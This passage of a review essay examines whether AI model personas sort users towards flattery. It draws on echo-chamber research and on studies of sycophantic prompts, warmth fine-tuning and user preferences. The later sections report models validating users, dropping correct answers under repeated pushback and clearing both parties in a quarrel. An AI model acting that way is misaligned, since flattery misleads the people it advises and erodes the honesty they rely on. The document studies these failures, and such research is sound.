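People who mostly see one side's views may have had strong opinions first, so researchers have to change what people see to find out its effect. Nyhan and colleagues did this for three months around the 2020 election with 23,377 consenting Facebook users. For a randomly chosen half, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed.

| Source of posts | Normal feed | Altered feed |
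|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

People with the altered feed saw less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. But their political attitudes showed no detectable change on any of the eight main measures, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. The study was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change in their feed.

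Nyhan and colleagues offer several explanations for the null result. Facebook supplies only part of anyone's information, and people are hard to persuade during a bitter election. For ethical reasons, the experiment also reduced like-minded content rather than increased it, and an increase might polarise people more than a reduction calms them. A flattering assistant would increase like-minded content, so the null result is less reassuring about assistants than it first appears.

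Adding opposing sources seems to have had slightly more effect than removing friendly ones. In 2018 the economist Ro'ee Levy randomly offered American Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. The offers changed which news sites people visited. Those who got outlets from the other side felt slightly less hostile towards the opposing party (by about 0.03 standard deviations), but Levy found no effect on their political opinions. Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out an effect that small.

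In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla made a much larger change to people's media use by paying regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. After a month, the viewers had changed some of their attitudes and some of their factual beliefs, including beliefs about the pandemic. Broockman and Kalla attribute part of this to what each channel leaves out, since someone who watches only one learns a one-sided set of true facts. When the payments ended, most participants went back to their old viewing habits, and the effects had largely faded two months later.

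Even committed partisans can learn from the other side if somebody pays them to watch it for hours, but few of them keep watching. The experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues suggests that less committed people are easier to persuade. They assigned 1,757 people to read two articles, which were either about education policy and presented as coming from Fox or MSNBC, or about grocery shopping. The views of people who normally read little news moved towards those of whichever channel they were assigned, while the views of heavier news readers hardly changed.

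The results for people with one-sided media diets depended on how the researchers identified them. When they used browsing records, any change came mainly from the channel on the person's own side. When they used stated preferences, the opposing channel seemed slightly persuasive. Many of these differences were not statistically significant, so both patterns are uncertain.

### Why the preference reaches less of life, and where it remains strong

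The preference for agreement may not be much weaker in real life, but people have fewer chances to act on it. In the data of Mangold and colleagues, news made up 0.8 per cent of website visits in the American sample and 2.7 per cent in the Spanish one. In every country, at least half of the participants never spent two minutes on any one political article in three months.

Those who do read the news often go to the same site out of habit, and many of the biggest sites draw readers from both the left and the right. Yahoo News's audience was split almost evenly between the two in 2016. People also choose stories by topic. Mummolo, in *News from the Other Side*, offered partisans pairs of news items and found that a source's political reputation had less effect on what they chose to read when the topic was relevant to them. A Republican whose local hospital is closing may well read about it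 in a newspaper he dislikes.

People also come across news while doing something else. Mangold and colleagues found the least sorting when people reached political news through a portal, and more when they went directly to a site or used a search engine. Chance encounters can widen the range of news people read, because challenging stories only slightly put off even the readers of partisan websites in Garrett's *Echo chambers online* (2009).

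A minority can still choose political news mostly from their own side. Suppose that 90 people each read two political articles a week, one from each side, while ten enthusiasts each read 50, all from their own side. The typical person reads both sides equally, but the enthusiasts account for 500 of the 680 articles read, or 74 per cent. Studies have found a similar pattern. Mangold and colleagues found that politically interested people were more selective than others and made most of the visits to political news. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) found that a small group of people did most of the viewing of these channels.

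The sceptics' case is therefore strong for the average person, who reads little political news and gets much of it from sources that people with opposing views also use. Amy Ross Arguedas and colleagues concluded in a 2022 review for the Reuters Institute that only small minorities, often a few per cent, get their news exclusively from partisan sources. Sceptics can also point out that Facebook users' attitudes hardly changed when their feeds changed.

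People who worry about echo chambers can reply that research should focus on people who follow politics closely, not on the average person. These people are the most sorted into like-minded audiences, and they probably have more influence on parties and candidates than people who never read the news. Averages that include visits to weather, sport and email portals hide this sorting. The experiments also lasted three months, which is a short time to undo opinions formed over decades.

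In a 2025 review of 129 studies, David Hartmann and colleagues suggest that differences in method explain much of the disagreement. Studies of who connects with whom online often find echo chambers, but studies of everything a person sees tend not to, and neither do surveys.

The sceptics seem right that few people live in sealed echo chambers. The worried side has the better evidence on how strongly people favour like-minded sources when they do read about politics, at least for the United States since 2016. Neither side has shown that one-sided news diets make people much more extreme.

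### Whether a persona setting is like a news diet

News readers choose each article separately, though usually out of habit. A user who sets ChatGPT to Friendly makes one choice, and it applies to later conversations until they change it. The closest equivalent in the media studies is a subscription. Levy's participants accepted one offer, and it kept changing what they read. Broockman and Kalla's viewers had to turn on CNN every evening, and most stopped when the payments ended. A persona needs no such effort, and people tend to leave settings alone, so its effects could last longer than those of paying people to change what they watch.

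An assistant also removes most of the chance encounters that broaden the news people see. Someone checking email on Yahoo may see a headline they would never have looked for, and a Facebook user may see posts from an uncle who votes the other way. In a private chat, nobody else is there to object. The assistant can still raise an unwelcome point, but that depends on how the company built it and perhaps on the persona the user chose.

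In the case of the cancelled dinner, the assistant also has only what the user has told it. ChatGPT can't call the friend to ask why they cancelled, whereas a newspaper can send a reporter to ask the other side.

In other ways an assistant resembles a web portal more than a partisan channel. People use the same assistant for recipes, spreadsheets and quarrels, so someone who chose the Candid persona for spreadsheets may also get bluntness they didn't seek when they ask about a friend. If questions where flattery does harm are as small a part of assistant use as political news is of web browsing, most users will seldom be at risk. But people may well ask an assistant about themselves more often than they read about politics.

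The personas on a menu also share one underlying model, whereas Fox and MSNBC have separate newsrooms and editors. The Friendly and Candid personas should therefore name the same election winner and give the same dose of a medicine, which limits how far two users' factual beliefs can drift apart. This protects users less in a quarrel, where the facts may be undisputed and the question is which to stress. Broockman and Kalla's finding about omission applies here too, since an agreeable persona could say only true things about the user's message and leave out that it was cruel.

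The usual measures would also miss any sorting among people who use the same assistant. If everybody used ChatGPT, an isolation index based on website visits would be zero, even if ChatGPT told half its users that they were right and the other half that they were wrong. Messing's complaint about newspapers would apply in an extreme form, and researchers would have to compare the answers people received.

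The media studies are also mostly about politics, on which many people made up their minds years ago. A user asking about a message they sent an hour ago may not have settled on a view yet, and could be more like the people in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiment who read little news and moved towards whichever channel they got. But the laboratory studies suggest that people defend what they have already done, which would make the same user eager for one answer and unwilling to listen to the other. Records of news reading can't show which of these is right, because they show which pages people open and not how they respond to a judgement of their own conduct.

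## Tests of models: whether a persona changes the substance of answers or only the tone

OpenAI says that its presets leave ChatGPT's capabilities unchanged, but nobody appears to have published an independent test of that claim on the presets. Researchers have instead built their own personas and compared the answers. Their results suggest that even if OpenAI is right, a preset might still change the substance of answers, because a model can keep all its knowledge and still give a different answer to a user who wants one.

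### One model with four sets of instructions

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four personas from OpenAI's GPT‑5.4‑mini by changing only the system prompt. They told the "objective" persona to correct errors directly and not to count a more forceful repetition of a claim as new evidence. They told the "soft-sycophantic" persona to affirm first, raise concerns gently and move towards the user's view if the user pushed back. They told the "hard-sycophantic" persona never to say that the user was wrong. The "baseline" persona had no added instructions.

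In the NLP Survey benchmark, a user states an opinion on a disputed question and the model picks one of two answers. The objective persona agreed with the user 54.8 per cent of the time, the baseline 71.7 per cent and the hard-sycophantic persona 89.5 per cent. A model that ignored the user's opinion would agree about half the time. The baseline exceeded that rate by about 22 percentage points, more than half the hard-sycophantic persona's excess of about 40 points.

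The other benchmarks covered advice, moral conflicts and facts:

| Share of cases (%) | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 50.1 | 78.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Tells both sides of a conflict they are not at fault | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |
| Right answer after repeated challenges (TruthfulQA) | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
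| Right answer to neutral exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |

All four personas did about equally well on general knowledge (last row), which would support OpenAI's claim. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the share of right answers at the end ranged from 8.7 to 81.9 per cent, depending on the persona. A company that tested its presets only on exam questions would miss this difference.

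The row on conflicts is the most relevant to the quarrel over dinner. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side, and counted how often a persona told both people that they were not at fault. If the user and the friend each consulted the hard-sycophantic persona, it would clear both of them about five times in eight.

The personas did not rank as neatly on every measure. When users said they really liked a piece of work, feedback became more positive in 94.7 per cent of comparisons for the baseline, 90.4 per cent for the hard-sycophantic persona and 65.2 per cent for the objective persona. Someone who wants praise for a poem may therefore gain nothing by switching from the default.

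These prompts are much more extreme than anything OpenAI describes. "Warm and chatty" concerns manner, whereas an instruction never to contradict the user concerns content, and it is unsurprising that a model follows it. The benchmarks therefore show how much a few lines of text can change the answers, but they don't measure how much the Friendly preset changes them.

### How people rated the four personas

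Naveed and Fain also ran two studies in which each participant used one randomly assigned persona. In the first, 200 Americans discussed content moderation on social media, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the objective persona lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline.

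The two sycophantic personas did no better than the baseline model on any of these ratings. Perhaps the baseline model already flatters people about as much as they like. If so, a company would gain little approval by adding a more flattering option, though it could still lose some by making the default more candid.

Participants changed their opinion rating in 36 to 39 per cent of discussions whichever persona they had, and the differences were well within chance. But confidence fell more often with the objective persona (13.9 per cent of discussions) than with the baseline (3.6 per cent), although the evidence for an effect on confidence became borderline once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

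In the second study, 198 people drafted two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from their assigned persona. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic one, but their final emails were not detectably better. Most participants already rated their written English as advanced, and a complaint about a wrong delivery may leave little room for candid feedback to improve it.

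The ratings can't show whether people dislike being contradicted or dislike a brusque manner. The objective prompt also included "Skip unnecessary praise and filler", while the sycophantic prompts asked for warmth, so tone and agreement changed together. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this limitation.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tried to change only the tone. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), they took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT‑4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, prints the instructions. The rewrites had to validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend, but also "preserve all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content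 without change".

Ibrahim and colleagues then fine-tuned five existing models on the rewritten replies, adjusting the numbers inside each model so that its own replies became more like the examples. None of the examples was meant to teach the models to agree with mistakes. They compared each warm model with its original on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

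The warm models made more errors on all four. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, although the abstract gives 10 to 30. Medical errors rose by 8.6 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for the public, gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

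The gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned being sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and 12.1 when the user both stated a wrong belief and expressed emotion. Anger and happiness made no reliable difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

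Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Standard tests would therefore have shown little of the problem, as with Naveed and Fain's personas.

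### A dispute over what caused the errors

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data caused much of the accuracy loss attributed to warmth. They rebuilt the experiment with 15,870 conversations and added a control that the original lacked, a model trained on the same replies without rewriting (neutral training). On a test of common misconceptions, one Llama model's accuracy fell from 74 to 65 per cent after either neutral or warm training. A DeepSeek model's accuracy on trivia fell from 49 to 35 per cent after neutral training and to 44 per cent after warm training.

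This is a serious objection, but it doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models stayed accurate after training on the same conversations. Model size may explain part of the conflict. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only models with about eight billion parameters, while Ibrahim and colleagues' cold control used larger ones, which seem to lose less accuracy when retrained. The question format may also matter. Shi and colleagues tested misconceptions by multiple choice, where a model can't soften a correction so much that it disappears, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer freely.

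Shi and colleagues' test of sycophancy also had little room to detect harm from training, because their three models avoided the sycophantic answer only 4 to 6 per cent of the time beforehand.

Some of their own results point towards warmth. In a second experiment, they trained the models on tasks closer to the tests, with either warm replies throughout or a tone suited to each task, such as direct for mathematics and firm where the user was fishing for agreement. On MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true, all three models scored lower after the uniformly warm training:

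| Honesty score on MASK (%) | Original | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 55 | 62 |

The evidence for an effect of sadness looks weaker. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, the warm models' scores did not consistently fall more than the originals'. On medical reasoning, for example, the original Llama model's score fell from 43 to 29 per cent, while the warm model's fell only from 53 to 49. This was partly because the original sometimes referred emotional users to crisis services and left the medical question unanswered.

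Together, the two papers make it likely that warmth training can reduce accuracy somewhat, particularly when the right answer would contradict the user. The size of the reduction probably varies a lot with the model and the training data, and the 7.4-point figure cannot be assumed to apply to a commercial assistant.

### Prompted personas and trained ones

Prompting and training can produce similar-sounding replies, but a prompted persona disappears when the company removes the prompt, while a trained persona is part of the model. Training can also teach more than the trainer intended, because the model also picks up traits that tend to accompany the intended one. In human writing, warmth often accompanies a reluctance to contradict people.

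One would therefore expect prompts to have weaker side effects, and Ibrahim and colleagues found roughly this when they gave three of the original models the warmth instructions as a system prompt. The loss of accuracy was smaller on average and less consistent, but when users stated a wrong belief, it reached 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

Shi and colleagues found that prompts had inconsistent effects. The same warmth instructions lowered GPT‑4o‑mini's trivia score from 73 to 62 per cent but raised a Llama model's mathematics score from 39 to 65, probably because the long prompt also led it to show its reasoning. A different prompt, which asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones, gave GPT‑4o‑mini its best trivia score.

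ChatGPT's presets can't be classed simply as prompted or trained, since OpenAI used both a system prompt and a training reward for Nerdy. Models kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI retired the preset. GPT‑5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins more often than the model before it because its training had begun before the company found the cause. If OpenAI trained Friendly in a similar way, the studies of trained warmth apply to it at least in part. OpenAI also withdrew a flattering GPT‑4o update that had begun as an attempt to improve the default personality, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

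### Warmth without agreement, and agreement without warmth

It is easier to test whether a model can be kind while disagreeing if researchers score kindness and agreement separately, as Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) do in *FIGS*. In one of their examples, a frustrated team leader wants help with a complaint that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A reply can acknowledge the frustration and still point out that lateness doesn't prove intent. It can also fail by endorsing the accusation or by ignoring how the team leader feels.

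They ran 500 such scenarios on eight widely used models, with a simulated user who sent five messages and pushed back along the way. Under an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 per cent of the scenarios designed to test for it, but only one of the eight was often cold. A prompt that put accuracy first cut sycophancy sharply in every model and made the replies colder. For four models, Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. Two of the four show the range:

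| System prompt | GPT‑6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT‑6 Astra: cold | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Firm and warm | 8.2% | 0.9% or less | 24.9% | 1.8% or less |

So a warm persona need not be an agreeable one, though the accuracy-first prompt always produced the least sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the third prompt against their own scoring rules, which probably makes its results look better than they should. They also wrote two versions of each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed on only one version, they kept that one. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

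Both kinds of failure were most frequent in conversations about family and friends, and 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. A user who compared Friendly and Candid on a single question could easily conclude that they gave the same advice, even though their advice might differ once the user objected.

A persona's character seems to predict how much it agrees with users. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had simulated users ask them to agree with an opinion. In nine of the models, the more agreeable personas were also more sycophantic, with correlations of up to 0.87. But in most models the average persona was less sycophantic than the plain assistant. One Llama model agreed 36 per cent of the time without a persona and 5 per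 cent with one. These personas had jobs and life histories, unlike presets, but the result gives reason to doubt that Default is the neutral option. Friendly might agree with users more than Candid does and still agree less than Default.

A model can also agree with users without being warm. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT‑4o. Two versions praised the user and two were neutral in tone. Within each pair, one version took the user's side once that was clear, and the other kept giving pros and cons. All four drew on the same body of facts, so the versions that took the user's side did so by stressing some facts and playing down others.

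Participants then rated how authentic the assistant seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Takes the user's side | Gives both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When an assistant praised people and also changed its view to match theirs, they became suspicious, which lowered their trust. They found a neutral-sounding assistant that took their side more authentic than one that stayed balanced. They also felt less irritation and resistance towards assistants that agreed with them, whatever the tone (d of about 0.4).

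The differences in authenticity are small, and participants hardly noticed the contrast in tone that Sun and Wang tried to create. They rated the complimentary versions 4.97 for warmth and praise, and the neutral ones 4.81. If the pattern is real, though, the persona with the warmest name might not be the riskiest. A user who picks Professional or Efficient because they distrust flattery could get the same agreement in a drier tone and believe it more readily.

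### What can be said about ChatGPT's own presets

The first condition for sorting towards flattery is that the personas differ in substance. Some personas clearly do, but this remains unproven for the ones on ChatGPT's menu. TechRadar's reviewer spent a weekend with the settings and found that they could make ChatGPT sound like a human resources department or an overdramatic friend, which is a finding about tone. On OpenAI's help page, the sample replies in all seven styles include the fact that some ants farm fungi. But the user has no personal stake in that question, and none of the sample questions comes from a user who holds a false belief or has treated somebody badly.

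The best guess is that Friendly and Candid give the same answer to most factual questions and differ more when a user is upset, mistaken or arguing back. The difference is probably much smaller than the one between Naveed and Fain's objective and hard-sycophantic personas, because OpenAI asks Friendly to bring up trade-offs and says it held its earlier personalities to a standard on sycophancy.

A proper audit would not be hard to design. It would present every preset with the same disputes, each told from both sides, and record the model's verdict after the user has objected several times. It would also have to include the Default preset to show whether switching to Friendly increases or reduces flattery.

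## Experiments in which people choose between agreeable and candid assistants

Even if personas differ in substance, they will sort people only if people choose between them based on that difference. In early 2026, two research teams let people talk to assistants that agreed with them to different degrees, then asked which they wanted to use again. The results seem to conflict, since a majority picked the sycophantic assistant in one experiment, while people in the other liked a more sycophantic assistant slightly less than an ordinary one.

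### A personal problem and three unlabelled assistants

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of people seeking personal advice. The fifth comes closest to a persona menu. In that study, 500 American adults each described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discussed it with three assistants for three turns each. The assistants appeared in random order as Model A, Model B and Model C, so participants could learn their styles only from the replies. Participants then picked the model they would most want to continue talking to.

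All three assistants ran on GPT‑4o and had the same instructions about tone and format. The researchers prompted the sycophantic assistant to agree with users and support their views. A model tends to agree with users even without such instructions, so for the neutral assistant, GPT‑4o first wrote an ordinary reply, and a second pass removed any language that validated or affirmed the user. For the challenging assistant, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which the user appeared to ask for flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

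The sycophantic assistant got 273 of 500 votes (54.6 per cent), compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. The effect size was 0.46 on Cohen's w, which measures how far a set of shares departs from chance; by convention, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Going by the reported test statistic, the other two assistants got 125 votes (25.0 per cent) and 102 votes (20.4 per cent), so between a fifth and a quarter of participants wanted to go on talking to the assistant that challenged them.

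The laboratory studies usually offer two sides, so this comparison leaves out people who chose the neutral assistant. Of the rest, between 69 and 73 per cent preferred the sycophantic assistant to the challenging one. The average for articles was about 66 per cent. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how those who chose the neutral assistant would have split, but the preference for agreement seems at least as strong with a conversational assistant as with articles.

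People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that theirs gave the most objective advice. People who choose flattery because they enjoy being understood are harder to dissuade than people who mistake it for better advice.

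Feeling understood matters less when people rate in advance what they want from an AI. In the first of the five studies, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important different kinds of support would be, either from an AI or from someone close to them. Those thinking of a person rated emotional support (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) as much more important, while both groups rated practical information about equally. This looks like a gap between stated and revealed preference, but the evidence is indirect because different people answered different questions, and people can want more comfort from a friend while still wanting some from an assistant.

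The choice did not depend on which assistant people had tried first. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no reliable difference between topics, but 500 people spread over many topics is a weak test. A bigger worry is that the neutral assistant's replies had gone through an editing step that the sycophantic assistant's replies had not. Text with every affirming phrase removed may seem cold even when it is fair, so some people may have chosen the sycophantic assistant to avoid that coldness.

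The team concludes that offering personality or style options is "unlikely to be sufficient" to remedy sycophancy, because people who had a choice still preferred the sycophantic assistant. That seems right, but the experiment had no group without a choice, so it can't show whether offering one increases or reduces the use of sycophantic assistants. If a company offered only a sycophantic assistant, all its users would have one, whereas 45 per cent of participants in this experiment turned it down after trying the alternatives.

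### Thirty decisions and a chance to keep the chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested a much wider range of decisions. They gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, most of which economists had used before. The tasks included splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, deciding how much money to send to a stranger, estimating a tax bill, and saying what they would pay for two bags of coffee. In most tasks, participants' decisions could affect what they earned.

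After reading each task, participants said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone or to chat first with either a baseline assistant or a more sycophantic one. Each participant went through all three conditions over the ten tasks. The chats lasted two and a half to four minutes, and the suggested opening message included the participant's leaning.

Both assistants had instructions to be friendly and concise. The more sycophantic one had one extra sentence telling it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning" and in their reasons. The baseline assistant also tended to favour the participant's leaning. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported that leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic assistant.

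After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they wanted one of their later conversations to use the same chatbot or a different one. The researchers put one of these choices into effect for a random 1 per cent of participants, which gave everybody a small reason to answer sincerely. Half the chats used GPT‑4o and half the newer GPT‑5.2, so the answers also show how much people valued a newer model.

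| | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

The effects of sycophancy are all tiny. The 1.5-point drop could be chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 points to zero, so it does not show that people dislike extra flattery. For these tasks, the experiment does rule out any noticeable rise in demand when an ordinary assistant becomes more flattering. The question was also sensitive enough to detect a preference for the newer model.

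A weakness is that participants who asked for a different chatbot didn't know what they would get. Some participants may have stayed because the chatbot was familiar, or switched to try something new. This should affect both assistants about equally, but it probably makes any real difference between them look smaller.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people seek AI advice where it helps them least. Before each decision except the last, participants said whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one with an AI. They were more likely to choose the current task if it was complex or had a correct answer, and less likely if it was a moral one. They also tended to choose tasks for which they later found the chat more useful. The study found no evidence that they sought advice where it did least to move them away from their initial leaning, and the estimates suggested a slight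 tendency to do the opposite.

### Why sycophantic advice brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann tested the common fear that a sycophantic adviser will push users further in the direction they already lean. They measured the gap between the average decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. A chat with the baseline assistant reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth, even though the assistant mostly took each person's side. The more sycophantic assistant reduced it by only 0.03, which is well within chance.

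Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic assistant would widen the gap, but the estimates showed it narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only the coffee task showed even weak evidence of widening.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn from the advice while allowing for the flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person leans towards putting $700 of the $1,000 into the stock fund and another leans towards $300, while the assistant's information points to $500. The assistant is sycophantic, so it suggests $550 to the first person and $450 to the second. If both know from experience that assistants shift their advice about $50 towards the user's view, they can work back to $500 and move towards it.

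If the assistant instead shifts its advice by $150 to flatter users, it will suggest $650 and $350. Users who still allow for only $50 will take its honest advice to be $600 and $400, so the advice will narrow the gap between them less. On this account, flattery distorts decisions most when there is more of it than people expect.

On tasks with a correct answer, a chat with the baseline assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People with opposing leanings ended up closer together when the assistant stated more objective facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. People who used AI at least weekly outside the experiment also converged more than less frequent users, as one would expect if they had learned to discount its compliments. But the convergence findings are correlations, and frequent users may differ in other ways. The researchers did not measure discounting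 directly.

They found little support for some rival explanations. Longer chats did not bring people's views closer together, so extra time to think is probably not the reason. Supportive arguments also did not make the opposing ones more effective, which would be expected if flattery made people more receptive to criticism.

Convergence doesn't necessarily mean improvement, though. People estimating the same tax bill should reach the same answer, but those with different appetites for risk may reasonably hold different investments. In the experiment, people became more confident in decisions like choosing investments, but there is no independent way to tell whether that confidence was justified.

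### Whether the two experiments conflict

The results most likely differ because the two teams tested different ranges of affirmation. Ibrahim and colleagues removed the validating language from their neutral assistant, so it probably affirmed participants less than the assistants they were used to. Conlon and Schwardmann started with an ordinary assistant, which already favoured the user's side, and made it favour that side more. If people want only a limited amount of affirmation, they will prefer a sycophantic assistant to a neutral one but will not prefer one that is even more sycophantic.

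Naveed and Fain found that people were less satisfied with an objective persona than with the ordinary model, but no more satisfied with sycophantic personas than with the ordinary one. Only about 50 people rated each persona, and each person tried only one, so the study could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. Still, the conversations were about public policy, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on a contrast between personal dilemmas and economic tasks.

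Demand for agreement may still depend on the subject. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants leaned one way but had not yet decided, and Festinger expected people in that position to search fairly impartially. The participants could also often earn more by answering correctly. None of the tasks asked them to judge how they had treated a friend, and the laboratory studies predict the strongest demand for agreement in that situation. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects in matters closer to people's identity.

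In the economic tasks, the more sycophantic assistant also mentioned fewer objective facts, and it gave the correct answer less often in tasks that had one. Its usefulness rating fell about twice as far as its enjoyment rating, so participants may have minded the missing facts more than the praise. Fewer objective facts bear on a question like whether to forgive a friend, which could help explain why affirmation won votes in one experiment and slightly lowered ratings in the other.

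The sizes of the two results are hard to compare because participants compared the assistants in different ways. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants heard three responses to the same problem within minutes, then had to pick one. A forced choice counts slight and strong preferences equally, so if everyone had slightly preferred the sycophantic assistant, it would have received 100 per cent of the choices. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants judged one chatbot at a time, on a different task each time, which makes contrasts in style harder to notice. This could explain why the differences they reported were so small, but it is less likely to explain why those differences were in the opposite direction.

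The two questions also concerned different needs. Someone who wants to continue a conversation about their own troubles may want company, while someone choosing a chatbot for a later task needs help with a problem they haven't seen yet. Participants' choices could affect what they received only in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and even there the chance was low and only one short chat was at stake.

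An experiment could settle most of this by having people discuss the same personal problem with a neutral assistant, an unmodified one, a mildly sycophantic one and a more sycophantic one, and then choose among them. Ibrahim and colleagues did not offer an unmodified assistant, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not offer an assistant less agreeable than the unmodified one.

### Whether assistants already flatter people about as much as they like

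Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give users close to the amount of validation they want, which economists call their "bliss point". If so, most people would not want the extra validation an agreeable persona offers.

They have some evidence about what companies offer. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some released in 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline assistant, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version. There has been no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

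A stable level of flattery could mean that companies have found the level customers like, or that customers want more and companies are holding back. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT‑4o update may be an example of holding back. So the comparison of models can't establish a bliss point without evidence from users.

The best evidence on how users' liking for an assistant changes with the strength of a trait concerns friendliness more than agreement. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a Llama model's internal activity as it ran to set how relationship-seeking its replies were, on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm and personal), with the unaltered model at 0. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for four weeks of short weekday conversations.

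People found the model most engaging at +0.5 and liked it less at +1. Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at about +0.28. On that estimate, companies were already close to the most popular setting but could still have increased their assistants' appeal a little by making them warmer. The friendliest version also displayed emotions and claimed to have had its own experiences, which may put people off for reasons unrelated to agreement.

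The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A choice made after three turns, like the one in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, might therefore overstate how much people would want the same assistant after a month. However, the same team's three-week study found that people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic assistant, so the appeal of agreement may not fade as the appeal of friendliness does.

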